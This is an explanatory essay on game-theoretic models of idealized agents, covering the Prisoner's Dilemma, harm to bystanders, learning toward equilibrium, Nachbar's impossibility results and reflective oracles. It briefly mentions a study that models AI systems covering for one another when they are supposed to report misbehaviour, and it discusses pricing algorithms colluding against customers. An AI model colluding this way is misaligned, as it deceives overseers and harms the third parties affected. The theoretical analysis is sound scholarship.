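# What formal models of idealized agents say about cooperation and bystanders

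## Players, equilibria and bystanders

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have developed a part of it that deals with idealized agents, which have as much computing power as they need and always choose whatever best serves their goals. Such agents may come to know a great deal about one another, either from long experience or because each can inspect how the others work. Does this knowledge lead them to cooperate? If it does, what happens to people who are affected by that cooperation but had no say in it? Making these questions precise enough to answer requires some standard theory.

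### The running game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual test case for cooperation. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried it out in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the game itself, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, simultaneously and without a binding agreement. The running example here uses the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

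| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

All eight numbers in the table follow from one rule. A player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Let a₁ be 1 if player 1 cooperates and 0 if it defects, and define a₂ likewise for player 2. Then player 1's payoff is 3a₂ − a₁ and player 2's is 3a₁ − a₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of such an "exchange game". Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each decides separately whether to give their cap to the other. Suppose each cap is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person. Measured from the outcome where both keep their caps, the payoffs are those in the table.

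Defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it yields 3 instead of 2, and against a defector 0 instead of −1. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. A player can see this from its own payoffs, without predicting the other's choice. So two rational players both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. In this version, the gain from defecting is always exactly 1, but in other Prisoner's Dilemmas it can depend on what the other player does.

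### Equilibrium and repetition

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of the running game is mutual defection. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by such a change. A player that cooperates with probability p in the running game would gain p by switching to certain defection, so the ε-Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies in which neither player cooperates with probability above ε. When ε = 1, this includes every pair, even mutual cooperation. The strength of a theorem that establishes only approximate equilibrium therefore depends on the size of ε.

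A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, but it is also the only outcome that both players would be better off changing together.

A player's *minmax value* is the highest payoff it can get when all the others act to keep that payoff as low as possible. In the running game, player 2 hurts player 1 most by defecting, and player 1's best reply is to defect too, which gives it a payoff of 0. Each player's minmax value is therefore 0, the same as its equilibrium payoff.

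In a repeated game, the same two players play repeatedly, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. A *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later payoffs, so a payoff in round t counts δᵗ⁻¹ times as much as the same payoff in the first round. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be another round. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ gives an average payoff per round, which can be compared with payoffs in the single game.

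Repeating the game lets players threaten to punish defection. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Continued cooperation averages 2 a round. A player who defects gets 3 once and 0 in every later round, an average of 3(1 − δ), which is no better than 2 as long as δ is at least 1/3. The threat works only if the players never know that a round is the last. In a known last round, defection can't be punished later, so both defect. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, defection in the second-to-last round can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

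The *folk theorem* generalizes the example. If players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could jointly produce can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than its minmax value. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for equilibria in which players would actually carry out their threats. Their result needs no further condition for two players, but for three or more it assumes a condition on the payoffs that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

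In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat can simply be mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the single game and holds both players to their minmax values. Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* that this is enough to ensure that every feasible payoff above those values can be sustained in equilibrium if the players are patient. For such players, cooperating in every round is an equilibrium, but so is defecting in every round, or cooperating in any fraction of rounds in between. The folk theorem thus shows that patient players can cooperate, but doesn't predict whether they will.

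### Someone with no move

Everything above would still hold if each cooperative act also poisoned a river. The people downstream are *bystanders*, meaning that their welfare depends on what the players do but they have no action in the game. Let A be the set of joint actions, each of which lists one action for every player. A bystander enters the model only through a function w that assigns a level of welfare to each joint action in A.

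In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) use a welfare function for the third parties whom pricing algorithms may harm. They count a threat-backed arrangement among the players as collusion when it pushes that welfare below its Nash level. In *The Samaritan's Curse*, Basu (2020) lists the bystander's payoffs in a second table beside the players' own. He also notes that a purist could treat the bystander as another player with only one available action.

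For the running game, let each cooperative act cost one bystander 3, so that w = −3(a₁ + a₂).

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | −1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under mutual cooperation, the players get 4 between them and the bystander loses 6. This is a Pareto improvement for the players, but not once the bystander is counted. If payoffs can be added across people, it has the lowest total in the table. The bystander's loss does not change the players' incentives, so defection is still dominant by the same margin, and the same discount factor sustains cooperation in the repeated game. Treating the bystander as a player with only one action, as Basu does, gives the bystander no protection. Such a player's minmax value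 is the worst payoff the others can impose on it, here −6, so requiring that it get at least this much rules out no outcome.

Cooperation between the players may also benefit the bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both the defence budgets of military rivals and the prices of two competing firms among the situations that people model as Prisoner's Dilemmas. If the rivals cooperate by holding their budgets down, neighbouring countries may well be safer. If the firms cooperate by holding their prices up, their customers pay more. The players' payoffs can be identical in the two cases, with only the sign of w differing. "Cooperation" therefore describes how the players act towards each other and doesn't imply that the result is good. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual cooperation in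 the Prisoner's Dilemma to model something undesirable, AI systems that cover for one another when they are supposed to report misbehaviour.

### Who is not a bystander

Unlike a bystander, a player that does badly in a game can still choose its best reply to what the others do, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two large firms leave a smaller rival out of their price agreement. The rival can undercut them or offer one of them a better deal, and they cannot force its payoff below its minmax value, which allows for its best reply. The same is true of a very weak player. A corner shop between two supermarkets may be able to set any price without noticeably affecting them, but the price affects the shop's own profit, so it can choose the best price given what the supermarkets do.

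Modellers sometimes leave out a party that could act. For example, a model might treat the people downstream of a factory as bystanders even though they could block the road to it. One way to check is to add the party to the game with the options it really has and see whether the other players' equilibria change. A true bystander has only one action, so adding it doesn't change them. If the equilibria do change, the original model was wrong about the other players as well as the party it left out.

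When a player cares about a bystander, the player's payoffs change, but the bystander still has no actions to choose. A child whose parents are bargaining over a divorce has no move in the bargaining, however much both parents love it. A player's concern also doesn't guarantee that the bystander does better. Basu shows this with a game in which two players each choose A, B or C. If the players are selfish, the only equilibrium is for both to choose B, which gives them 104 each and the bystander 6. If they instead value the bystander's earnings as much as their own, they prefer both choosing A to both choosing B, because A gives them 102 each and the bystander 20, a combined value of 122 to each player. But a player who expects the other to choose A does better with B, which gives that player 120 and the bystander 4, for a combined value of 124. Both choosing B is no longer stable either,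 since switching to C raises a player's combined value from 110 to 112. The only equilibrium is now for both to choose C, which gives the bystander 4, less than the 6 it gets when the players are selfish. Basu built the game to show that this can happen, so it isn't evidence of how often it does.

### Customers, animals and future people

The customers of a cartel are the standard example of a harmed third party, though an imperfect one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the German petrol market, where the adoption of price-setting algorithms raised stations' margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Drivers can respond by driving less or filling up elsewhere. Economists normally include that response in the stations' profits as demand, which leaves drivers with no further move, and w can record what they lose. Calling them bystanders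 is then a fair simplification, unless customers can organize or the state can act for them. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage, alleging, as Sivachandran and Paleja recount, that its pricing software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases. If landlords expect such a suit, a game with only landlords as players leaves out an opponent they face.

Animals fit the definition of a bystander better, although some could be players. A player needs only a set of actions and a ranking of outcomes, and a wolf could have both. Hens whose owners agree on a cage size are bystanders to that agreement because nothing the hens can do affects what either owner gets out of it.

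People who are not yet born cannot act before the players have finished, so they fully meet the condition of having no action. But w may not make sense for them. If the players' choices determine who will exist, w has to assign a welfare level to a person even in outcomes where that person doesn't exist. Defining w for whoever is alive at some later date avoids this problem, but w then no longer describes anyone in particular.

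### What "idealized" means

"Idealized" here refers to two assumptions about the agents. First, they have unlimited computation, or at least enough that running out never determines the result. Second, they maximize expected utility exactly. An agent assigns a probability to everything the others might do, weights its payoff in each case by that probability, and takes the action with the highest total, without slips or rules of thumb. These assumptions don't make the agent morally ideal. Its payoffs contain everything it wants, so if they don't include w, w has no effect on its choice.

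Unlike agents who care only about their own payoffs, people behave differently when their cooperation harms outsiders. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by Johnsen and Kvaløy, where the players gained at the public's expense, subjects cooperated *more* when their cooperation hurt a third party. Other experimenters have found that harm to outsiders makes people cooperate less.

Idealization also supports cooperation less than one might hope. In a game with a known last round, perfectly rational players who are certain of each other's rationality defect throughout. Theorists restore cooperation by using less ideal players, who settle for nearly the best payoff, are run by very small machines, or are unsure whether the other player is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it perhaps unfortunate that cooperation should come from such deficiencies "rather than from some additional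 capacity". Theories of idealized agents add such a capacity, for instance by letting each player submit a program that reads the other's program before it acts.

Two questions apply to every such model. The first is whether it predicts cooperation, meaning that every outcome possible under its assumptions is cooperative, or only permits it, as the folk theorem does. The second is whether the cooperation covers only the players or also bystanders, whose welfare appears in nobody's payoff.

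## The grain of truth problem

In the running game, a player's beliefs about the other affect its best choice only if the game is repeated, because defection is dominant in a single play. Suppose two players have cooperated so far, and player 1 expects player 2 to defect in round 10. Player 1 would then prefer to defect in round 9. But player 2 would plan to defect in round 10 only if it expected player 1 to defect soon afterwards, and that expectation depends on what it thinks player 1 believes. Each player's best strategy therefore depends on its beliefs about the other player, whose strategy depends on beliefs about it.

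More computing power doesn't end this regress. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that if each player's strategy were a program that predicted the other by running it, player 1 would simulate player 2 simulating player 1, and so on forever. Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where everyone's beliefs are already correct, but this doesn't explain how they became correct. One possible explanation is that the players learned from playing.

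### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that learning can lead players to Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. The players repeat the same finite game forever, discount later payoffs and see every action (perfect monitoring). Each player knows its own payoffs and holds a prior over the strategies the others might use. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its beliefs. A strategy is a complete plan for the repeated game, with a probability for each action after every possible history.

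The remaining condition is that the true course of play must be *absolutely continuous* with respect to each player's prior beliefs. This means that every player must give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use, including events that no finite number of rounds can settle, such as player 2 defecting infinitely often. The simplest way to satisfy the condition is for each player's prior to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

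By the theorem, for any ε above 0, there is almost surely a round after which play is within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce. The players need not know one another's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

The proof has two parts. First, the players' forecasts become accurate. Second, since each player chooses a best response to its forecasts, its strategy ends up close to a best response to what the others are really doing. The second part has a gap, because players can remain wrong about situations that never arise. If two players always cooperate, neither finds out how the other would have reacted to a defection. Kalai and Lehrer close the gap by constructing a different set of strategies that produces nearly the same play but prescribes the reactions to deviations that the players expect.

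The theorem concerns equilibria of the repeated game, where the folk theorem applies, so the agents may end up cooperating forever or defecting forever. Their priors help determine which of these happens.

### Why forecasts merge with the truth

Suppose player 2's strategy is deterministic and player 1's prior gives it a probability of 1/1000. The probability that player 1 assigns to everything it has seen player 2 do is the product of the probabilities it gave to player 2's action in each round. This product can never fall below 1/1000, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Each time player 2 does something that player 1 thought at most 50% likely, the product at least halves. Ten halvings would bring it down to 1/1024, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts. By the same reasoning, player 1 can give the actual action a probability of 99% or less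 in at most 687 rounds.

Long-range forecasts improve too. The product never rises and never falls below 1/1000, so it approaches a positive limit. The product of the remaining factors must therefore approach 1, so player 1 becomes almost certain of the entire future course of play.

If player 2 randomizes, player 1 can learn only the probabilities of player 2's moves, and the argument must use expected values. Let w be the prior probability of the true strategy. For any history h, let Q(h) be its true probability and P(h) the probability that player 1 assigned to it. Then P(h) ≥ wQ(h), so ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ≤ ln(1/w). The expected value of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) is the sum, over all rounds so far, of the expected *relative entropy* between the true probabilities and player 1's forecast, a measure of error that is 0 only when the two agree. Player 1's expected total error over an infinite game is therefore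 at most ln(1/w), which is about 6.9 when w is 1/1000. Because this total is finite, the expected error per round tends to 0.

A player can learn to forecast the next round without a grain of truth. For example, player 1 might believes that player 2 is tossing a coin of unknown bias, and spread its prior continuously over all possible biases. Player 1 then gives the exact bias a probability of 0 but still learns to forecast the next toss. However, its prior fails the test of absolute continuity, because if the true bias is 0.3, the long-run share of heads will almost surely be exactly 0.3, and the prior gives that event a probability of 0.

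### Stating the problem

It is hard to ensure that both players' priors contain a grain of truth, because each player's best response depends on its own prior, and the other player's prior has to include that best response. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over that same class. If both players' priors give positive probability to every strategy in such a class, then both can play a best response from the class, and each prior will contain a grain of truth.

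A class that contains only one equilibrium solves the problem trivially. Each player is correctly certain of the other's strategy and plays a best response to it. But the players have nothing left to learn, so choosing this class assumes the equilibrium play that learning was supposed to explain.

At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior can give positive probability to every strategy in it. For any n, a prior can give a probability of at least 1/n to at most n strategies, so the strategies with positive probability can be put in a numbered list. Even the strategies that ignore the other player correspond to infinite sequences of cooperation and defection, and no numbered list contains all of those. A cleverer forecasting method would not help. For any such method, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996)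 describes a strategy that defeats it. In each round, the strategy takes whichever of two actions the method gives a probability of 1/2 or less, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 1/2.

A class of intermediate size can fail to contain a player's best response. Suppose a player knows that its opponent's strategy remembers only the last ten rounds, but not which such strategy it is. The player does best to watch for longer than ten rounds and adapt, which no strategy in the class can do. Adding a strategy that does this makes the class richer, and the best response to the richer class is usually more complicated still.

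### Grim triggers

For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kalai and Lehrer gave an example of a small class of strategies that works. A *grim trigger* gₜ cooperates until t rounds have passed or either player has defected, then defects forever. The class contains gₜ for every whole number t, including g₀, which always defects. It also contains g∞, which cooperates as long as both players have done so.

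A player with a prior over this class has a best response inside it. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best reply is to do the same. Until then, the player has seen only cooperation, so it only has to choose the round in which it will defect if nobody has done so yet. Every such plan is a grim trigger, so it belongs to the class. In the running game, for example, a player who is sure of facing g₉ does best with g₈ if its discount factor is above 1/3. It cooperates for eight rounds and then defects one round before its opponent would.

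Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action, is enough to break the class's grain of truth property, according to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016). In the running game, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player thinks it 70% likely that it faces g₁ and 30% likely that it faces tit-for-tat, with a negligible probability for everything else. The best strategies in the enlarged class are g∞ and tit-for-tat, each with an expected discounted total of 6.77. The player can get 6.94 by cooperating in round 1, defecting in round 2, and then choosing based on what the other player did in round 2. If the other player defected, it was g₁, and the player keeps defecting. If the other player cooperated, it was tit-for-tat, and the player goes back to cooperating, accepts one round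 of retaliation, and gets 2 a round from then on. This strategy is outside the enlarged class, because no grim trigger goes back to cooperating after defecting, and tit-for-tat would not have defected in round 2.

### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar showed that in many games the failure is much more general. His main example is *matching pennies*, in which each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round.

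Suppose each player thinks that the other is using one of three strategies, which are to play heads every round, play tails every round, or toss a fair coin every round. Nachbar points out that if they were right, they would quickly learn to forecast each other. But none of the three is a best response to this prior, because a best response has to react to what the player learns. One obvious best response for player 1 is to play either side in round 1 and then keep playing whatever player 2 showed in that round. Similarly, player 2 can keep playing the opposite of what player 1 showed in round 1. If both show heads first, player 1 plays heads from then on and player 2 plays tails. After seeing a head followed by a tail, player 1 is certain that it is facing a coin-tosser, and no run of tails, however long, can change its mind. It loses every round from the second onwards. In the published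 version of the paper, Nachbar (1997) states the general result that each player will choose a strategy that its opponent "was certain would not be played".

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2005) gives a later version of the theorem whose premises are easier to separate. The premises apply to a pair of strategy sets, one for each player, and each set contains the player's strategies that the other player takes seriously.

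| Premise | What it requires | Sets that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | If both players use strategies from the sets, each one's forecasts become accurate, except in a vanishing share of rounds | All strategies |
| Caution | If a strategy is in a set, so is any version of it that only relabels its actions, such as playing tails wherever it played heads | The grim triggers, which don't include "always cooperate" |
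| Symmetry | Whatever procedure one player might follow, the other might follow too, with its own actions substituted | Finite automata for one player, all computer programs for the other |
| Purity | For each randomizing strategy in a set, the set has a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability | A fair coin toss and nothing else |
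| Consistency | Each player's set contains strategies as close as one likes to a best response to its beliefs, after every history it thinks possible | Always heads, always tails and a fair coin toss |

Nachbar proved that in a large class of games no beliefs satisfy all five. In matching pennies, the argument begins with any deterministic strategy s in player 1's set. Player 2 could defeat s by following the same procedure but showing the opposite side of the coin each round. Nachbar calls this strategy the "evil twin" of s. By caution and symmetry, the twin is in player 2's set. By learnability, player 1 would learn to forecast the twin if it played s against it. Player 1 would then foresee losing 1 in every round, when it could average 0 by tossing a coin. So s is not a best response, and the same argument applies to every deterministic strategy in the set.

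Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. A strategy that randomizes can be a best response only if every action it might take is equally good, so a deterministic strategy that picks among those actions is also a best response. By purity, the set contains such a deterministic strategy, but by the twin argument it can't be a best response. Hence no strategy in the set is a best response, which contradicts consistency. The proof also covers approximate best responses, which may fall slightly short of the maximum payoff.

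The theorem holds at any level of patience for games in which a player who commits to one action can't guarantee itself its minmax value, such as matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. In other games it holds if players are sufficiently impatient and neither has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Defection is such an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Nachbar notes that the repeated version avoids this form of inconsistency. If players are very impatient, defecting in every round is a best response to any belief. This isn't true for patient players, as the tit-for-tat example shows, but the failure in that example depends on the particular class and prior.

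### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's players are Bayesians with diverse priors. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) drops both restrictions. Its players may have any prior, any discount factor below 1 and any method of forecasting that relies only on observed actions. The paper adds uncertainty about payoffs. Before a repeated game of matching pennies begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs, which then stay fixed.

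The argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both players in matching pennies forecast well, and one is certain to play heads. The other foresees this and picks the side that wins against heads. The first foresees that too, and so would switch to tails. Both players can therefore forecast well only if they randomize.

A rational player randomizes only when its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Say the history so far leads player 1 to forecast heads with probability 0.127. Let a and b be its payoffs from playing heads against heads and against tails, and c and d its payoffs from playing tails against each. Player 1 is indifferent only if

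0.127a + 0.873b = 0.127c + 0.873d.

The forecast can't adjust to make this true. Player 2 has never seen player 1's payoffs, so player 1 can't use them to predict what player 2 will do. Each possible history thus yields one fixed equation. There are only countably many finite histories, so payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution have probability 0 of satisfying any of these equations. Therefore neither player ever randomizes, and in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

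Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with players who look ahead, since they might coordinate on a predictable pattern that involves no randomness. But the game is nearly zero-sum, so if both players forecast well, neither can expect to gain more than a tiny amount. If either player's next move were predictable, the other could exploit it to gain more than that. Both must therefore randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence among the payoffs. Foster and Young conclude that if the random shifts are small enough, then with probability 1 some player never learns to predict the other and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

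Under *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the other will choose its actions with the frequencies seen so far. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach those of the equilibrium, so an outside observer might not notice that the players still fail to predict each other from one round to the next.

The theorem doesn't apply to the running game with small shifts, because defection remains dominant if every payoff moves by less than 1/2. Foster and Young extend a weaker form of the result to every finite game when the shifts follow a normal distribution. Such shifts can be of any size, so there is some chance that the payoffs end up close to those of a game in which prediction fails.

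### Which premise to give up

A solution to the grain of truth problem has to drop at least one of Nachbar's premises. Fictitious play drops consistency. It is equivalent to Bayesian learning by players who are each certain that the other is tossing a coin of fixed bias, although neither is. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than the other. He would rather keep consistency and learnability, which leaves the diversity conditions as the ones to drop. His versions of these conditions ignore payoffs. He allows that a prudent player who considered payoffs might reasonably violate them, but he has no theory of how. Dropping symmetry alone may not help. In his example, one player's strategy set consists of automata and the other's consists of programs, and the sets are still inconsistent.

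Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens the learnability requirement instead. To reach equilibrium, players need only learn to predict optimal play, not everything their opponent might do. With this change, learning is consistent in many of the games covered by Nachbar's theorem, including an important class of coordination games.

A class containing every strategy a computer could carry out leaves less choice, because it naturally satisfies caution and symmetry, since relabelling a program's actions is trivial. If the class is also to be learnable and consistent, it must give up purity. In matching pennies, its best responses must then be randomized, and the deterministic strategies that would do equally well against the same beliefs must lie outside the class. Randomizing avoids the evil twin problem because no strategy can reliably mismatch a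 coin toss.

A solution can also avoid Foster and Young's theorem by assuming that payoffs are computable instead of drawn from a continuous distribution. The theorem holds for all payoffs except a set with probability 0, and the computable payoffs form such a set because there are only countably many programs. In 2016, Leike and colleagues found a class along these lines using reflective oracles, which answer questions about what randomized programs will do and sometimes answer at random.

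## Reflective oracles

No program can correctly predict the output of every program. If one could, someone could write a program that obtains its own source code by a standard technique, runs the predictor on it, and outputs 0 if the prediction is 1 and 1 otherwise. Any prediction about this program would be wrong.

Players who try to predict each other run into the same problem. As in Foster and Young's argument, two deterministic players can't both predict each other correctly in matching pennies. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that this holds even if the players are programs with unlimited time and each other's source code. A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that tells whether an ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help, because it would let a player predict only ordinary programs, and the other player also uses the oracle.

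Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by asking about probabilities and letting the device answer some questions at random.

### Definition

The programs in this theory can toss coins and can put questions to a device called an *oracle*. Each question names a program T and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may itself consult the oracle. If T always stops and outputs 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle answers as follows:

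- If the probability is above p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

Each answer uses fresh randomness, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers.

A program can use these answers to measure T's probability to any precision. It first queries p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. But no number of queries can confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2, because the oracle may give either answer at 1/2. This limit on what the oracle reveals prevents the contradiction.

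Some programs may run forever. Suppose a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must behave as if T output 1 with some probability q between 0.3 and 0.5, answering yes for every p below q and no for every p above it. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. This *completion* gives every program output probabilities that sum to 1, even a program that never stops.

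### The self-defeating machine

Suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

If x were below 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle would then have to answer yes every time, so x would be 1, a contradiction. If x were above 1/2, T would output 1 with probability below 1/2, so x would have to be 0, again a contradiction. So x must be 1/2 for every reflective oracle. This is allowed because T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may randomize in that case. If T asked about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give x = 0.3.

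If a machine instead outputs 1 after the oracle answers yes and 0 after it answers no, its probability of outputting 1 can be 0, 1/2 or 1. There is therefore more than one reflective oracle, and different oracles can give different answers about what the same program will do.

### Why reflective oracles exist

For a single question, an answer is easy to find. Suppose T asks the oracle only this question, a limited number of times. Let f(x) be the probability that T outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes with probability x. If f(x) is above p for every x, the oracle can always answer yes, and if f(x) is below p for every x, it can always answer no. Otherwise, since f is a polynomial and therefore continuous, f(x) equals p for some x, and the oracle can answer yes with that probability.

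The difficulty is to answer every question consistently at once, because changing one answer affects every program that asks the question. Fallenstein and colleagues start with two lists. One gives the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question, and the other gives a supposed probability that each program outputs 1. They then define the permitted revisions of these lists:

- The revised answer to a question is yes if the program's supposed probability is above p, no if it is below p, and anything if it equals p.
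- The revised probability for a program is the supposed probability for the program as it will stand one step later. If that step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the revised probability is an average over the possible results.

If a pair of lists is a permitted revision of itself, it describes a reflective oracle. Such a pair exists by a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The theorem requires that any average of two permitted revisions also be permitted. This condition would fail if the oracle had to give a definite yes or no at equality, so the proof depends on letting it randomize there.

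Oracles can also be constructed directly from Nash equilibria. Suppose each of n questions is about a program that consults the oracle at most B times and asks it only questions from this set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. Other players imitate the main players to represent repeated calls, and the rest play a variant of matching pennies that forces the imitation to be exact. The game for the self-defeating machine has three players.

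### Approximating an oracle

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists, but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is *limit-computable*. For each of the oracle's answer probabilities, an ordinary program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to the correct value, but it can't compute how close its current estimate is.

The program puts all possible questions in a numbered list and works in stages. At stage k it has tentative answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the results contradict the answers. It then adds a question and refines the earlier answers slightly. If no refinement passes the check, it backtracks and tries another set of answers. There are only finitely many sets to try at each stage, and the existence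 of a reflective oracle guarantees that some sequence of refinements can continue forever. Each stage's answers therefore change only finitely many times, but the program can never determine whether it will have to backtrack again.

No reflective oracle can be computed to a known accuracy. If one could, then without asking the oracle, a machine could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question about the machine's own output, to within 1/3. It could then output the opposite answer. The machine is deterministic, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 0 or 1. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two, so the machine's output would contradict the oracle.

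Many reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. For a program that never stops and never consults the oracle, q can be any number between 0 and 1, so the digits of q can encode any information. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every probability distribution over sequences is computable given some reflective oracle.

### Choosing an action with one question

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2. This probability is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and 1/2 if they are tied. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. It always chooses a best action, because the oracle can randomize only when the two are tied. An agent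 with more actions can compare them in turn, keeping the better one each time.

An agent that measured u₀ and u₁ separately might never act if they were equal, because more precise measurements would never show which was larger. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to infinitely long games, in which each utility is an expected discounted total. Because rewards are bounded and later ones count for less and less, a program can estimate this total to any desired accuracy by looking far enough ahead.

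In the running game, adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 4 puts them on the required scale. Defection is then better than cooperation by 1/4, whatever the other player does. If action 1 is defection, E outputs 1 with probability 5/8. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes, and both players defect.

Predicting each other doesn't help the players cooperate here, because E compares the two actions while holding the other player's program fixed. This is *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes. Even two players with identical programs defect, since neither treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

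### Nash equilibrium and matching pennies

When two such agents play each other, player 1's E contains player 2's program, which queries the oracle about an E that contains player 1's program. This doesn't cause an endless simulation, because each program queries the oracle once and then stops. Each player chooses a best response to what the other actually does, so they play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that, for every Nash equilibrium of a single-round game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it.

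In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads and y the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 wins if the coins match, so its expected payoff is y from heads and 1 − y from tails. If action 1 is heads, its E outputs 1 with probability (1 + y − (1 − y))/2, which equals y. Player 1 is therefore asking whether y is above 1/2. By the same calculation, player 2 is asking whether 1 − x is above 1/2.

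If y were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, so y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails and player 2 would always show heads, so y would be 1, again a contradiction. So y must be 1/2, and by a similar argument, so must x. Neither player sets out to randomize, but the oracle's answers make both do so. Because the answers are independent, neither player can tell from its own answer which side the other will show.

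Now change the game so that both players win if the coins match. Player 1 still asks whether y is above 1/2, but player 2 now asks whether x is. Both showing heads, both showing tails and both randomizing equally are each consistent with some reflective oracle. The players' programs are the same in all three cases, so the choice of oracle alone determines which equilibrium they play. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* discusses attempts to find "cooperative oracles", which would select equilibria that are good for the players. The existing results on cooperative oracles use a different setting from the usual existence proof.

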